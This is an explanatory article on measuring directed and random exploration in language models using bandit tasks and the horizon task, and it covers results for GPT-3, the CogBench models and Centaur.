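# Testing language model agents for directed and random exploration

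## What directed and random exploration are

Exploration means choosing an option for the information it may provide, even if the reward is lower now. A learner has to balance this against exploitation, which means choosing the option that has worked best so far. For example, a diner can find a better restaurant only by going somewhere other than their favourite, but will eat many poor meals if they try a new place every night.

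Psychologists distinguish directed from random exploration. In directed exploration, an agent chooses an option because it can learn more from that option. In random exploration, the agent's choices depend less on which option looks best, so it tries other options partly by chance. Researchers can distinguish the two in people by using simple gambling tasks. Since 2022, they have also given these tasks to large language models, the text-generating systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, because developers increasingly use them as agents that make one decision after another.

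### The multi-armed bandit and regret

Many of the tests are versions of the multi-armed bandit, in which an agent repeatedly chooses among options with unknown average rewards and sees only the reward of the option it chose. *A Tutorial on Thompson Sampling* (Russo, Van Roy and colleagues, 2017) explains that "one-armed bandit" is old slang for a slot machine, which tends to rob its players. A multi-armed bandit is a slot machine with several levers, so researchers call the options "arms".

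Take two machines. Machine A pays one coin on 60 percent of plays and machine B on 40 percent, but the player does not know this. Someone who did know would always play A and expect 0.6 coins a play. Each play of B therefore loses 0.2 coins on average. Regret is the total of these expected losses, so a player who chooses B in 30 rounds out of 100 has a regret of 30 × 0.2 = 6 coins. The general definition in *Analysis of Thompson Sampling for the multi-armed bandit problem* (2011) works the same way for any number of arms:

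expected regret = sum over all arms of (best arm's average − this arm's average) × (expected number of plays of this arm)

Regret depends on the true averages, so playing B adds 0.2 coins of regret even if B happens to pay out. Researchers need to know those averages to calculate regret, so they use artificial bandits whose averages they set themselves.

The simplest strategy is greedy choice. The player tries each arm once and from then on follows one rule, where m is an arm's average reward so far:

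greedy: choose the arm with the largest m

This rule can leave the player stuck on the worse option. In 16 percent of games, the first play of A pays nothing (a 40 percent chance) and the first play of B pays a coin (also a 40 percent chance). A's average is then 0, while B's average can never fall to 0 because it already includes a coin. The greedy player therefore never plays A again, and since only plays of A give information about A, the player can't correct the mistake. Regret then grows by 0.2 coins every round, to about 20 coins after 100 rounds and about 200 after 1,000.

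A longer trial period makes getting stuck less likely but doesn't rule it out. Krishnamurthy, Harris and colleagues (2024) report in *Can Large Language Models Explore In-Context?* that if the player starts with n samples of each arm, the probability of getting stuck shrinks no faster than roughly 1/√n. They also simulated greedy choice on a five-armed bandit where the best arm gave a reward 60 percent of the time and the others 40 percent. In 48 percent of 1,000 runs, greedy choice never picked the best arm in the last 50 of 100 rounds.

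Greedy choice sometimes does well. On an easier bandit with four arms, where the best paid off 75 percent of the time and the rest 25 percent, Krishnamurthy and colleagues found the same failure in 19 percent of runs, yet greedy choice had a slightly higher median reward than two algorithms that explore. *Be Greedy in Multi-Armed Bandits* (2021) also cites proofs that greedy choice performs well in special settings, including some with very many arms. A high score on an easy bandit is therefore weak evidence of exploration. A useful test needs arms with payoff rates close enough that early luck can mislead the agent.

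### Two algorithms that explore

Researchers compare people and language models with two standard algorithms that avoid the greedy trap. The first, upper confidence bound (UCB), adds a bonus to each arm's average. The bonus is large for an arm with few plays and shrinks as the plays accumulate. If n is the number of times the agent has played an arm, the rule is:

UCB: choose the arm with the largest m + √(C/n)

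The constant C sets the strength of the bonus. In theory it should grow with the logarithm of the number of rounds, but Krishnamurthy and colleagues set it to 1, which tends to work well in practice. Suppose a player has tried A once and won nothing, and has tried B ten times and won four coins. A scores 0 + 1 = 1 and B scores 0.4 + 0.32 = 0.72, so UCB chooses A next.

Thompson sampling, which dates from a 1933 proposal for clinical trials, uses chance instead of a bonus. The algorithm keeps a probability distribution for each arm, covering the average rewards that are plausible given the results so far. The distribution is wide for an arm with few plays and narrow for an arm with many. In each round the algorithm draws one value, θ, from each arm's distribution:

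Thompson sampling: draw θ for each arm, then choose the arm with the largest θ

For machines that pay one coin or nothing, it is common to start by treating every payout rate as equally likely. Each arm then has a beta distribution with parameters 1 + (number of payouts) and 1 + (number of failures). In the history above, A's draw is higher than B's 36 percent of the time, so the algorithm will probably return to A within a few rounds.

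With both algorithms, regret grows roughly as the square root of the number of rounds, so the average loss per round shrinks towards zero. A greedy player stuck on the wrong arm loses the same amount every round.

An example from Russo and colleagues shows how differently the rules treat uncertainty. An agent has played two arms a thousand times each and a third arm only five times. The table gives the UCB scores with C = 1 and the probability that Thompson sampling chooses each arm next.

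| Arm | Plays | Payouts | Average | UCB score | Thompson sampling's chance of choosing it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 600 | 0.60 | 0.63 | 82% |
| 2 | 1,000 | 400 | 0.40 | 0.43 | about 0% |
| 3 | 5 | 2 | 0.40 | 0.85 | 18% |

Greedy choice takes arm 1 and will probably do so forever. UCB takes arm 3, which could still turn out to be the best. Thompson sampling usually takes arm 1 but sometimes tries arm 3. A cruder method, ε-greedy, makes the greedy choice most of the time and picks an arm at random with a small probability ε. Its random picks are equally likely to be arm 2 or arm 3, even though a thousand plays have almost ruled out arm 2.

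### How the algorithms map onto the two kinds of exploration

In 2018 the Harvard psychologist Samuel Gershman used these algorithms to separate the two kinds of exploration in people. He linked UCB to directed exploration, because its bonus steers choices towards the less certain arm. The size of this effect depends on relative uncertainty, meaning the difference in uncertainty between the arms.

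He linked Thompson sampling to random exploration. The reason is clearest with two arms and bell-shaped (normal) distributions, a case worked out in *Dopamine encoding of novelty facilitates efficient uncertainty-driven exploration*. Write m₁ and m₂ for the estimated averages and s₁ and s₂ for the standard deviations, which measure how uncertain each estimate is. In its simplest form, the result is:

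probability of choosing arm 1 = Φ( (m₁ − m₂) / √(s₁² + s₂²) )

Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns 0 into 50 percent and large positive numbers into nearly 100 percent. The two uncertainties affect the probability only through their combined size, so swapping s₁ and s₂ doesn't change it. The arm with the higher average is always the more likely choice, but its probability moves closer to 50 percent as total uncertainty grows.

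The two strategies therefore affect choices differently. *Dopaminergic genes are associated with both directed and random exploration* (Gershman and Greshake Tzovaras, 2018) tested this with a game in which each arm was labelled "safe" if it paid the same amount every time or "risky" if the amount varied. When one arm is safe and the other risky, directed exploration should make people more likely to choose the risky arm, even if the two look equally good. Random exploration should make people less sensitive to the difference between the arms' average payoffs when both arms are risky than when both are safe.

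The 116 participants each played 30 games of ten choices and showed both effects. Relative uncertainty shifted their preference between the arms without significantly changing how sensitive they were to the averages, while total uncertainty changed that sensitivity without significantly shifting their preference. *Dissociable neural correlates of uncertainty underlie different exploration strategies* (Tomov, Truong and colleagues, 2020) repeated the game with 31 people in a brain scanner. The shift towards the risky arm was clear again, but the effect of total uncertainty was weaker and fell just short of statistical significance in the direct comparison. People seem to use a mixture of the two strategies.

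Thompson sampling corresponds strictly to random exploration only when there are two arms. In the table above, arms 2 and 3 have the same average, yet Thompson sampling tries arm 3 in 18 percent of rounds and arm 2 almost never. So with three or more arms, the algorithm favours uncertain options over more certain options with the same average. A language model whose choices resemble Thompson sampling on a five-armed bandit is therefore not necessarily exploring at random.

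Researchers also differ over what "random exploration" covers. Gershman and Greshake Tzovaras use the term only for randomness that increases with total uncertainty, and treat a person's general level of randomness as separate. *Comparing Exploration—Exploitation Strategies of LLMs and Humans* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses it more broadly, for unpredictable choices that don't explicitly account for uncertainty. Under the broader definition, a model can score high on random exploration just by being erratic.

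### How a language model plays a bandit

A language model plays by reading and writing text. Krishnamurthy and colleagues, who tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2, used a procedure that is typical of the field:

1. A program writes a prompt that describes the game. There are five coloured buttons, each pays 1 or 0 with a fixed but unknown probability, and the goal is to collect as much reward as possible in a stated number of rounds.
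2. The program adds the results so far, for example that the blue button paid 1 and the green button paid 0.
3. The prompt ends by asking which button to press next, and the model replies with a colour in a fixed format that the program can read.
4. The program draws a reward for that button, adds the result to the record and sends the model the updated prompt.

Zhang and colleagues used much the same loop, with the past choices and rewards in JSON, a structured text format.

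The model's weights, the numbers that training has set, do not change during the game, so the model has to work out what it can about the buttons afresh each round from the record in the prompt. Researchers call this in-context learning. UCB and Thompson sampling have exact counts, whereas a language model may have to count and average a long list of results itself. How the experimenter presents that list can therefore affect how well the model plays.

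Language models also have a setting that people lack, the sampling temperature, which controls how random their output is. Researchers treat a model at temperature zero as deterministic. Krishnamurthy and colleagues ran most of their GPT-4 tests at zero so that any exploration would come from the model's own response to the game. Raising the temperature may make the model choose different buttons, or it may only change the wording around the same choice.

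Each round requires a separate query, so twenty games of 100 rounds take 2,000 queries for one combination of model, prompt and bandit. Each further combination takes another 2,000. Because of the cost, Krishnamurthy and colleagues ran only ten games for most prompts in their main GPT-4 experiments. With so few games, results can differ widely between prompts by chance.

### Why the distinction matters

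A model that presses all five buttons within its first ten rounds may be choosing the buttons whose results are most uncertain. It may also be working through the list in order, or its temperature setting may be making its choices vary. Variety alone doesn't show which explanation is right, because a program that picked buttons at random would also produce variety while ignoring every result.

Stronger evidence of directed exploration comes from a choice between two options that look equally good but differ in how much the agent knows about them. Random noise alone would split such choices evenly, so a consistent lean towards the less familiar option means that the agent is responding to its uncertainty about that option. Noise that rises with total uncertainty is also a response to missing information, but it does not favour the less familiar option.

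A preference for the unfamiliar option does not prove that an agent wants information it can use, because some people simply like or dislike the unknown. Researchers control for this by varying the horizon, which is the number of free choices left in a game. *The effect of atomoxetine on random and directed exploration in humans* explains that what a choice reveals can benefit a player with six choices left, but not a player with only one.

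Suppose machine A always pays 50 points. Machine B pays the same amount every time, but the player hasn't tried it and knows only that the amount is equally likely to be 30 or 60. B is worth 45 points on average, so with one choice left the player should take A. With six choices left, taking A every time earns 300 points. Trying B first earns 45 on average, and the player can then stay with B if it pays 60 or switch to A if it pays 30. The remaining five choices are worth 55 points each on average, for an average total of 320. An agent that accounts for this will try B more often in the longer game, while an agent that merely favors unfamiliar machines will try it equally often in both.

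The same comparison works for random exploration. Everyone's choices vary somewhat through inattention or mistakes, even when only one choice remains. If choices become noisier when more of them remain, the extra noise may serve exploration. If a language model's choices are equally noisy in short and long games, their variability is not evidence of random exploration.

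## The horizon task and how it is scored

*Humans use directed and random exploration to solve the explore-exploit dilemma* (Wilson, Geana and colleagues, 2014) describes an experiment built around this comparison of short and long games. Psychologists call it the horizon task, and researchers have since turned it into text prompts for language models. The task keeps the player's information the same and changes only the number of choices left, whereas Gershman's game varied the player's uncertainty.

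### How a game works

The player faces two slot machines. Each play pays between 1 and 100 points, and a machine's payouts vary around a fixed average with a standard deviation of 8 points. *Random Exploration is Random* (Luo, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) describes a version in which one machine averages 40 or 60 points and the other's average differs by 4, 8, 12, 20 or 30. Small gaps are hard to detect. If the averages differ by 4 points and the player has seen two payouts from each machine, the worse machine looks better in about three games out of ten.

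Each game has the same steps:

1. The screen shows the player how long the game will be.
2. For four rounds, the program tells the player which machine to play. These are the forced choices.
3. In an equal-information game, the player has to play each machine twice (a 2-2 split). In an unequal-information game, the player has to play one machine once and the other three times (a 1-3 split).
4. The player then chooses freely, either once (horizon 1) or six times (horizon 6).
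5. A new game starts, with new averages.

The forced choices let the experimenter decide what the player knows. In an ordinary bandit, that depends on the player's own earlier choices.

After a 1-3 split, one more play doubles the results from the less-known machine, from one to two, but only raises the other machine's from three to four, so a player who wants information should choose the less-known machine. After a 2-2 split, both machines offer the same amount of information, so if the player takes the one with the lower average, something else, such as noise, must explain the choice.

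*CogBench* (Coda-Forno, Binz and colleagues, 2024), a collection of seven psychology experiments for language models, presents the task as a short text prompt about a casino with two machines called J and F. The prompt lists four past payouts in dollars, gives the goal of earning as much as possible in the remaining rounds, and asks for a choice. The four payouts are the results of the forced plays, which the language model reads instead of making those plays itself. The horizon appears only in the few words that state how many rounds remain, so a language model that overlooks them will play short and long games the same way.

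### Why researchers score only the first free choice

At the first free choice, a short game and a long game can differ only in the number of choices left (the horizon). If players behave differently in the two games, the horizon is the likely cause.

That match disappears once the player has chosen freely. People mostly pick the machine that seems to pay more, so they also learn more about it, and soon the less-known machine is usually the one with the lower average. If the player then switches to it, the switch could be a search for information or a noisy choice, and the experimenter can't tell which from the data. *A causal role for right frontopolar cortex in directed, but not random, exploration* (Zajkowski, Kossut and Wilson, 2017) measured how quickly this happens. The correlation between which machine paid more on average and which one the player had tried more often was about zero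 at the first free choice and rose quickly afterwards.

Researchers leave the last five choices of a long game out of the main score. Those choices still give the player a reason to gather information at the start.

The one-choice game provides a baseline for pure exploitation, because the player can't use anything that choice reveals. *The dynamics of explore-exploit decisions suggest a threshold mechanism* (Phelps, Frisvold and colleagues, 2025) reports that an ideal player would have no decision noise at either horizon, and an information bonus of 0 points with one choice left and 3 points with six.

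Real players differ from this ideal even when only one choice remains, so researchers subtract the horizon 1 result from the horizon 6 result.

The subtraction can change the conclusion. Phelps and colleagues found that older and younger adults both raised their information bonus in the longer games, so both groups showed directed exploration. The older adults' bonus was smaller at both horizons, which might look like weaker directed exploration without the subtraction. The two groups were about equally noisy with one choice left, but the older group's noise rose less with six, so they showed less random exploration.

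### The choice model and the regression

Wilson and colleagues described the first free choice with a small equation. In the notation of Luo and colleagues, slightly simplified, it is:

probability of choosing machine a = L( (ΔR + A × ΔI + B) / η )

L is the logistic function, L(z) = 1 / (1 + e^−z), which turns a number into a probability much as Φ does in the formula for Thompson sampling. The other symbols are:

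- ΔR is machine a's average payout in the forced choices minus machine b's.
- ΔI is +1 if a is the less-known machine, −1 if b is, and 0 in equal-information games.
- A is the information bonus, in points.
- B is any preference for a's position on the screen, in points.
- η is the decision noise, in points.

Researchers estimate A, B and η separately for each person at each horizon. An increase in A in the longer games is directed exploration, and an increase in η is random exploration. *The dynamics of explore–exploit decisions reveal a signal-to-noise mechanism for random exploration* (Feng, Wang and colleagues, 2021) plots choice probability against the payout gap to show the two effects. A larger information bonus moves the S-shaped curve sideways, and more noise flattens it.

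Language model studies often use a regression that covers both horizons at once. Binz and Schulz (2022), in *Using cognitive psychology to understand GPT-3*, fitted it once to the unequal games and once to the equal games:

log-odds of the choice = b₀ + b₁ × gap + b₂ × long + b₃ × gap × long

Log-odds are the logarithm of p / (1 − p), where p is the probability of the choice, and the function L converts log-odds back into p. "Gap" is the difference between the two average payouts, and "long" is 0 when one choice is left and 1 when six are left. The slope on the payout gap is therefore b₁ in short games and b₁ + b₃ in long ones.

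For unequal games, the regression predicts whether the player chooses the less-known machine. A positive b₂ means that a longer horizon makes this choice more likely when the averages are equal, which researchers count as directed exploration.

For equal games, the regression predicts whether the player chooses machine J, and the payout gap is J's average minus F's. A negative b₃ means the gap influences choices less in long games than in short ones. Researchers count this as random exploration, so a more negative b₃ means more random exploration. Coda-Forno and colleagues used the same two coefficients as their scores.

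### A worked example

The coefficients in this table are invented. In the unequal games, the less-known machine is 5 points behind. In the equal games, the worse machine is 10 points behind, and the player has no preference for either label.

| Game | Choices left | Slope | Bonus | Log-odds | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unequal | 1 | 0.15 | 0 | 0.15 × (−5) = −0.75 | 32% choose the less-known machine |
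| Unequal | 6 | 0.08 | 0.8 | 0.08 × (−5) + 0.8 = 0.4 | 60% choose the less-known machine |
| Equal | 1 | 0.20 | none | 0.20 × (−10) = −2 | 12% choose the worse machine |
| Equal | 6 | 0.10 | none | 0.10 × (−10) = −1 | 27% choose the worse machine |

b₂ is 0.8 and b₃ is −0.07 in the regression for unequal games, and b₃ is −0.1 in the regression for equal games. This player shows both directed and random exploration.

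Only part of the rise from 32 to 60 percent comes from directed exploration. If the slope had fallen to 0.08 without any bonus, the player would still have chosen the less-known machine 40 percent of the time, because noise moves choice rates towards 50 percent and so raises the rate for a machine that is behind. Simply counting choices would attribute the whole increase to directed exploration, whereas the regression separates the effect of the bonus from the effect of noise.

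Dividing the bonus by the slope converts it into points. Here, 0.8 / 0.08 = 10, so in long games the player is equally likely to choose either machine when the less-known one is 10 points behind.

The two ways of scoring can disagree. Suppose an agent has a bonus of 6 points at both horizons, while its slope falls from 0.2 to 0.1. When the machines' average payoffs are equal, its log-odds of choosing the less-known machine fall from 1.2 to 0.6. The regression gives a b₂ of −0.6, which looks like a loss of directed exploration, even though the bonus is the same. A study that finds a large change in slope should therefore also report the bonus in points.

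A flatter slope may also mean either that the player's choices contain more noise or that the payouts carry less weight. Halving the weight on the payouts has the same effect on the slope as doubling the noise, so we can't distinguish the two from choices alone. Feng and colleagues also used people's response times and concluded that the main change was a weaker reward signal relative to the noise. A test that records only a language model's answers lacks this second measure, so a model that follows the listed payouts less closely in longer games will score as a random explorer whatever the reason.

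### How people score

Luo and colleagues provide the largest human baseline. They combined data from eight studies, with 1,392 participants aged 10 to 74 and about 169,000 games. Both horizon effects appeared again. With six choices left, people had a larger information bonus, and their decision noise was higher after both 1-3 and 2-2 splits.

A brain stimulation experiment also suggests that the two scores measure different processes. Zajkowski and colleagues used magnetic pulses to temporarily inhibit the right frontopolar cortex, at the front of the brain. This lowered the information bonus in long games by about 4.8 points and had no clear effect on decision noise. The experiment was small, but a single general tendency to explore would not easily explain the result.

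Matching the human baseline is not the same as playing well, because people often have a larger information bonus than the ideal player's 3 points, and their choices contain noise that the ideal player's do not. A language model with less random exploration than people may therefore be playing better. Too little directed exploration is a clearer weakness, because the ideal player values information when six choices remain.

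### Whether the extra noise is really random

Decision noise is any variation in choices that the choice model doesn't explain, and some of it may have a definite cause. Wang and Wilson (2026), in *Separating random and deterministic sources of computational noise in explore-exploit decisions*, give the example of someone who avoids their usual restaurant because an ex-partner has just walked in. A researcher who doesn't know about the ex would record the choice as noise.

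To look for such causes, Wang and Wilson gave people the same game twice, with identical forced choices and payouts, several minutes apart and without telling them. People would choose the same machine both times if their unexplained choices were a fixed response to what they saw, but would often choose differently if those choices were independent random draws. With independent draws, the player in the worked example, who takes the worse machine 27 percent of the time, would choose differently in 2 × 0.27 × 0.73 = 39 percent of repeated pairs.

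The 65 people in the main analysis fell between these extremes. Wang and Wilson estimated that about 14 percent of the variability was a fixed response to the results on the screen, with a plausible range of 5 to 29 percent. The remaining 86 percent is an upper limit on true randomness, because it also includes anything that differed between the two plays, such as where the person was looking or what had happened in earlier games.

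People may follow rules that are too complicated for the simple choice model to capture. To look for such rules, Luo and colleagues trained several kinds of neural network, which are more flexible, to predict the first free choice. They then tested the networks on games held back from training. The table shows how often the predictions were right, averaged across the networks.

| Prediction method | One choice left | Six choices left | Difference (percentage points) |
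|---|---|---|---|
| Simple choice model, everyone together | 80.7% | 73.2% | 7.5 |
| Neural networks, everyone together | 81.1% | 73.1% | 8.0 |
| Neural networks given each player's identity | 81.9% | 75.9% | 6.0 |
| Neural networks, each player's first game only | 82.8% | 75.3% | 7.5 |
| Neural networks given results from earlier games | 78.4% | 73.0% | 5.4 |

When the networks weren't given the player's identity, they predicted long games no better than the simple model did. Adding the player's identity helped, but long games remained harder to predict than short ones in every version. This difference also appeared in people's first game, so practice can't be the only cause.

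Choices became easier to predict as a long game went on. This fits the idea that people choose more randomly when information is more useful, although later in the game they have also seen more payouts and may have a clearer favourite.

These results make it unlikely that the extra noise comes only from an oversimplified choice model. They do not prove that the noise is truly random, because the networks could learn only from what the experiments recorded. Attention, boredom or small movements could determine a choice without appearing in the data. Luo and colleagues acknowledge this limit in their discussion, where they state their conclusion more cautiously than in their title.

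The noise score measures how poorly the regression predicts the choices, so a high score doesn't show that the choices are random. For example, a language model at temperature zero should always make the same choice when given the same prompt, but it can still receive a high noise score if it reacts to something the regression leaves out, such as the order of the payouts. Identifying the source of the unpredictability requires a separate test.

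### What else can affect the first free choice

A preference for a label or position can look like exploration. In equal games, a language model that always answers J would choose the machine with the lower average about half the time, so a simple count of "wrong" choices would make it look as random as a coin toss. The regression for equal games can detect the problem, because the payout gap has no effect and b₀ becomes very large. The regression for unequal games has no term for the label, so experimenters need to make J the less-known machine in half of those games at each horizon.

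Perseveration makes a player less likely to choose the less-known machine. In an unequal game, a player who repeats the machine that appeared most often will never choose the less-known one. A player who repeats the most recent machine will choose it in only a quarter of games if the forced choices come in random order. Binz and Schulz observed that GPT-3 tended to choose the machine that had appeared more often, and suggested that training on next-word prediction encourages this repetition.

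Comparing the two horizons removes from the score any habit that is the same in both, but a very strong habit can still hide directed exploration. Suppose a bonus adds 0.8 to the log-odds of choosing the less-known machine in long games. A player who would otherwise choose that machine 50 percent of the time would then choose it 69 percent of the time. For a player who almost always repeats the more frequent machine, the same bonus may raise the share only from 1 to 2 percent, a change that an experiment with few games would probably miss.

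In about half of unequal games, the less-known machine also has the higher average. If it gave 62 points on its only play and the other machine has averaged 50, a greedy player and an information seeker will both choose it. A purely greedy player therefore takes the less-known machine in about half of these games. Binz and Schulz describe any choice of the less-known machine in unequal games as directed exploration, as do Coda-Forno and colleagues, but a single choice is not reliable evidence of it. Their regressions are more reliable because they account for the payout gap and compare the two horizons.

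A player's expectations before the game can have a similar effect. Suppose a player expects machines to pay about 50 points and gives that expectation the same weight as one real payout. The less-known machine has paid 40 once, and the other has paid 40 three times. The player estimates (50 + 40) / 2 = 45 for the less-known machine and (50 + 40 + 40 + 40) / 4 = 42.5 for the other, and so prefers the less-known machine by 2.5 points without wanting to learn anything from it.

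Zajkowski and colleagues found that the task does not reliably separate such expectations from an information bonus at a single horizon. The change in the bonus between horizons was more reliable, since it did not correlate with the estimated expectation in their data.

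## What the horizon task found in language models

Binz and Schulz gave the horizon task to GPT-3 in 2022. GPT-3 lost fewer points than people did, but they found no directed exploration. Later tests of chat models gave similar results. The main exception is Centaur, a language model trained to imitate human choices, though researchers disagree about how well it explores when it plays by itself.

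### GPT-3

Binz and Schulz released their results as a preprint in 2022 and published them in PNAS in 2023. They used Davinci, the largest of the four GPT-3 models that OpenAI offered, and set the sampling temperature to zero. CogBench's casino prompt follows their method. The human results came from an earlier experiment.

GPT-3's average regret in the preprint was 2.72 points, against 3.24 for people. In short games, with one choice left, the two did equally well. In long games, people lost more than GPT-3 on the first choice but then improved more. By the last choice their regret was slightly lower than GPT-3's, although the difference was not statistically significant. Exploration should produce the pattern seen in people, because it raises regret at first and lowers it later. GPT-3's regret on the first choice was only slightly higher in long games than in short ones.

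The regressions test for exploration more directly. The numbers after ± are standard errors.

| Coefficient | What it measures | What exploration predicts | GPT-3's result |
|---|---|---|---|
| b₂, unequal games | Effect of a long game on choosing the less-known machine | Above 0 | −0.15 ± 0.27 (p = .58) |
| b₃, equal games | Change in the slope on the payout gap in long games | Below 0 | −0.02 ± 0.02 (p = .14) |
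| b₁, equal games | Slope on the payout gap in short games | No clear prediction | 0.18 ± 0.01 (p < .001) |

Neither exploration coefficient differs significantly from zero. Binz and Schulz concluded that GPT-3 did not use directed exploration and "simply ignored" the horizon. This conclusion is slightly too strong, because the 95 percent interval for b₂ runs from about −0.7 to 0.4. That excludes an effect as large as the 0.8 in the earlier worked example, but it does not exclude a small effect.

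GPT-3's strong bias towards the machine that had appeared more often could also have hidden a weak preference for information. People also tend to repeat their choices in many situations, but Binz and Schulz note that other processes seem to override this tendency in this task.

Binz and Schulz also read the positive slope, b₁, as a sign of "at least a rudimentary form of random exploration". This reading is hard to defend, because a positive slope shows only that the payouts influenced GPT-3's choices, which is also true of a player who never explores. The slope would be zero for a player who tossed a coin and very steep for one who always took the higher average.

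The size of the slope shows that GPT-3 sometimes chose the machine with the lower average. With a slope of 0.18 and no preference for either label, a player would choose the machine with the higher average in 86 percent of games when the gap is 10 points. The other 14 percent may not be exploration, because at temperature zero those choices were probably a fixed response to something the regression leaves out.

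GPT-3 did better on a test of information search in the same paper. The test uses a short story about a boy called Toma who keeps arriving late for school. In one version the reason is usually his bicycle, and in the other the reasons vary but often involve something he couldn't find. GPT-3 picked the more informative question to ask him in both versions. Binz and Schulz warn that GPT-3 may have met this story, or one like it, in its training data. GPT-3 was also asked outright which question was better for finding something out, whereas in the casino task it was told only to win as much money as possible and had to work out that information was worth having.

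Binz and Schulz suggest that GPT-3 lacked directed exploration because it had learned by predicting text, while people learn by asking questions and acting on the world. They recommend training models through interaction, but their experiment included no such model and so didn't test this explanation. They also caution that changing the task's text might change GPT-3's behaviour. *Exploring the Sensitivity of LLMs' Decision-Making Capabilities* (2023) later repeated the setup with other prompts and temperatures.

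### The models in CogBench

Coda-Forno and colleagues ran the horizon task on 35 models for CogBench, again at temperature zero. The benchmark's seven experiments yield ten measures of behaviour, including directed exploration, random exploration, risk-taking, learning rate and willingness to wait for a larger reward.

To compare such different measures, Coda-Forno and colleagues put them all on one scale, where 0 is the result of a random agent and 1 is the result of the average person:

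score = (model's result − random agent's result) / (average person's result − random agent's result)

A random exploration score near 0 means that the payout gap influenced a model's choices about equally in short and long games. It doesn't measure how consistent those choices were. An agent that tosses a coin in every game also scores 0, because it is equally noisy at both horizons and its b₃ is therefore zero.

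The paper discusses seven well-known models in detail, including GPT-4, Claude-1 and two versions of Meta's LLaMA-2-70. All of them except text-bison, a version of Google's PaLM 2, earned more than people did in the horizon task. Coda-Forno and colleagues concluded that the models earned these rewards mainly by exploiting, without exploring as people do.

LLaMA-2-70-chat was an exception, with a higher random exploration score than the average person. Meta made this model by training LLaMA-2-70 further on conversations and human feedback. The two versions differed markedly in random exploration, although they performed similarly across the benchmark's tasks. This suggests that further training can change how a model responds to the horizon, but one pair of models isn't enough to identify which part of the training was responsible.

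The high score also does not show that LLaMA-2-70-chat made noisier choices in order to learn. Suppose a model follows the payouts in short games but always answers J in long ones. Its slope falls to about zero there, so it scores high on random exploration even though its choices are completely predictable. To rule this out, a researcher would need to check the model's preference for each label separately at the two horizons.

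Coda-Forno and colleagues chart the other 28 models' scores in an appendix but do not discuss how those models explore. They tested whether models trained with human feedback behave more like people, and found that these models were 11.7 percent closer to people on average. That figure combines all ten measures, so it doesn't show whether human feedback makes exploration more human. None of their other hypotheses concerns exploration.

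Individual scores may also be imprecise, since the default was 100 simulations per model. If each simulation was one game and the games were split evenly, each combination of horizon and information condition had about 25 games. The margin of error on b₂ would then be at least ±1.1 in log-odds, wide enough to hide a substantial effect. The agreement between several models is better evidence than any one model's score.

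The models also had to choose J or F without first writing out the averages or considering how many rounds remained. The prompt ended with "A: Machine", and each model could add only one token, the unit of text a language model produces at each step. Coda-Forno and colleagues tried chain-of-thought prompts on five models, but only for probabilistic reasoning and a planning task called the two-step task. Chain of thought improved performance on both, so models that reason before answering may not show the same lack of exploration.

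### How a model can explore little and still earn more

The four forced choices already give the player much of the information they would otherwise have to explore to get. Before the first free choice, the player has seen at least one reward from each machine, and the better machine is often easy to spot.

We can estimate the remaining gain from exploration by imagining a player who never explores. After the forced choices, this player picks the machine with the higher average and stays with it. The table uses the payoff gaps that Luo and colleagues list, a standard deviation of 8 points and two forced choices on each machine.

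| Gap between the true averages | Chance of picking the worse machine | Average loss per choice |
|---|---|---|
| 4 points | 31% | 1.2 points |
| 8 points | 16% | 1.3 points |
| 12 points | 7% | 0.8 points |
| 20 points | 0.6% | 0.1 points |
| 30 points | less than 0.1% | almost 0 |

This player usually chooses the worse machine only when the two are similar, so a mistake loses few points. If all five gaps are equally common, the average loss is about 0.7 points per choice after a 2-2 split and 0.9 after a 1-3 split. Over six choices, the loss adds up to 4 to 5 points, while the better machine gives about 340 points in total. Even a perfect explorer could therefore score at most 4 to 5 points more than this player.

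Inconsistent choices can lose a player many more points. When the machines' averages differ by 20 points, a player who takes the worse machine in a quarter of games loses an average of 5 points per choice. The people in Binz and Schulz's comparison had a regret of 3.24, and their losses varied much more than GPT-3's (a standard deviation of 10.26 against 5.98), which fits occasional large mistakes. GPT-3's regret of 2.72 was also well above the imaginary player's. The comparison is rough because the gaps in Binz and Schulz's games may have been different. Still, it suggests that both people and GPT-3 would have gained more from following the averages consistently than from exploring better.

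A high reward in the horizon task is therefore almost no evidence that a model explores. Binz and Schulz similarly warned that standard psychology tasks may be too easy, and so make GPT-3 look more intelligent than it is. The low exploration scores still matter, because a model that doesn't explore loses little reward here but could lose a lot in a longer game with less information at the start.

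### Centaur, a model trained on human choices

In *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025) trained a language model to behave like the people in psychology experiments, rather than asking how an ordinary model explores. They made this model, Centaur, by further training Llama 3.1 70B, an open model from Meta, to predict each human choice in a dataset called Psych-101. The dataset describes 160 experiments in plain text and contains more than 10 million choices by about 60,000 people.

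Most of the paper tests how well Centaur predicts what a real person will do next from that person's record so far. For the horizon task, Binz and colleagues also had Centaur play on its own, with a program adding its choices and payouts to the prompt. Centaur's average reward was 54.12 points, compared with 52.78 for people. A statistical test supported the claim that the two averages were within 3 points of each other (p = .02).

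Three points is a wide margin for comparing exploration. In the estimate above, a player who never explores loses less than 1 point per choice compared with a perfect player, so similar rewards don't show similar exploration. The information bonus is more relevant. Binz and colleagues plotted its distribution for people and for Centaur's simulated games, and described the level of directed exploration as similar. They note that many other language models lack directed exploration.

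The horizon task was one of the 160 experiments in Psych-101, so Centaur's training data contained many examples of people choosing the less-known machine in long games. Centaur could reproduce that pattern without estimating what the information is worth, just as it could reproduce people's mistakes. The simulation therefore does not show that language models explore without being trained to. It does suggest that a lack of directed exploration is not a fixed limit of language models, since additional training on human choices can apparently produce such exploration.

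A game missing from Centaur's training data is a better test of whether it learned something more general. Binz and colleagues used Maggie's farm, which adds a third option to the horizon task. In predicting people's choices, Centaur's average log-likelihood corresponds to giving the option a person chose a probability of about 66 percent, compared with 54 percent for the original Llama model, 38 percent for a standard psychological model, and 33 percent for guessing among the three options. However, Centaur was again given records of real people playing, so the result shows that it could predict how people explore in a new game but does not show whether it would explore there itself.

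#### Does Centaur explore when it plays by itself?

Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues (2025), in *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind*, argue that accurate predictions of people's choices can hide how poorly a model plays the game itself. Their example is a simple program that usually repeats the previous choice. Suppose a person plays two machines, and the better machine becomes the worse one halfway through the game. The program predicts most of the person's choices correctly, because people mostly repeat themselves, and misses only the switch. But if the program plays the game itself, it never learns to switch.

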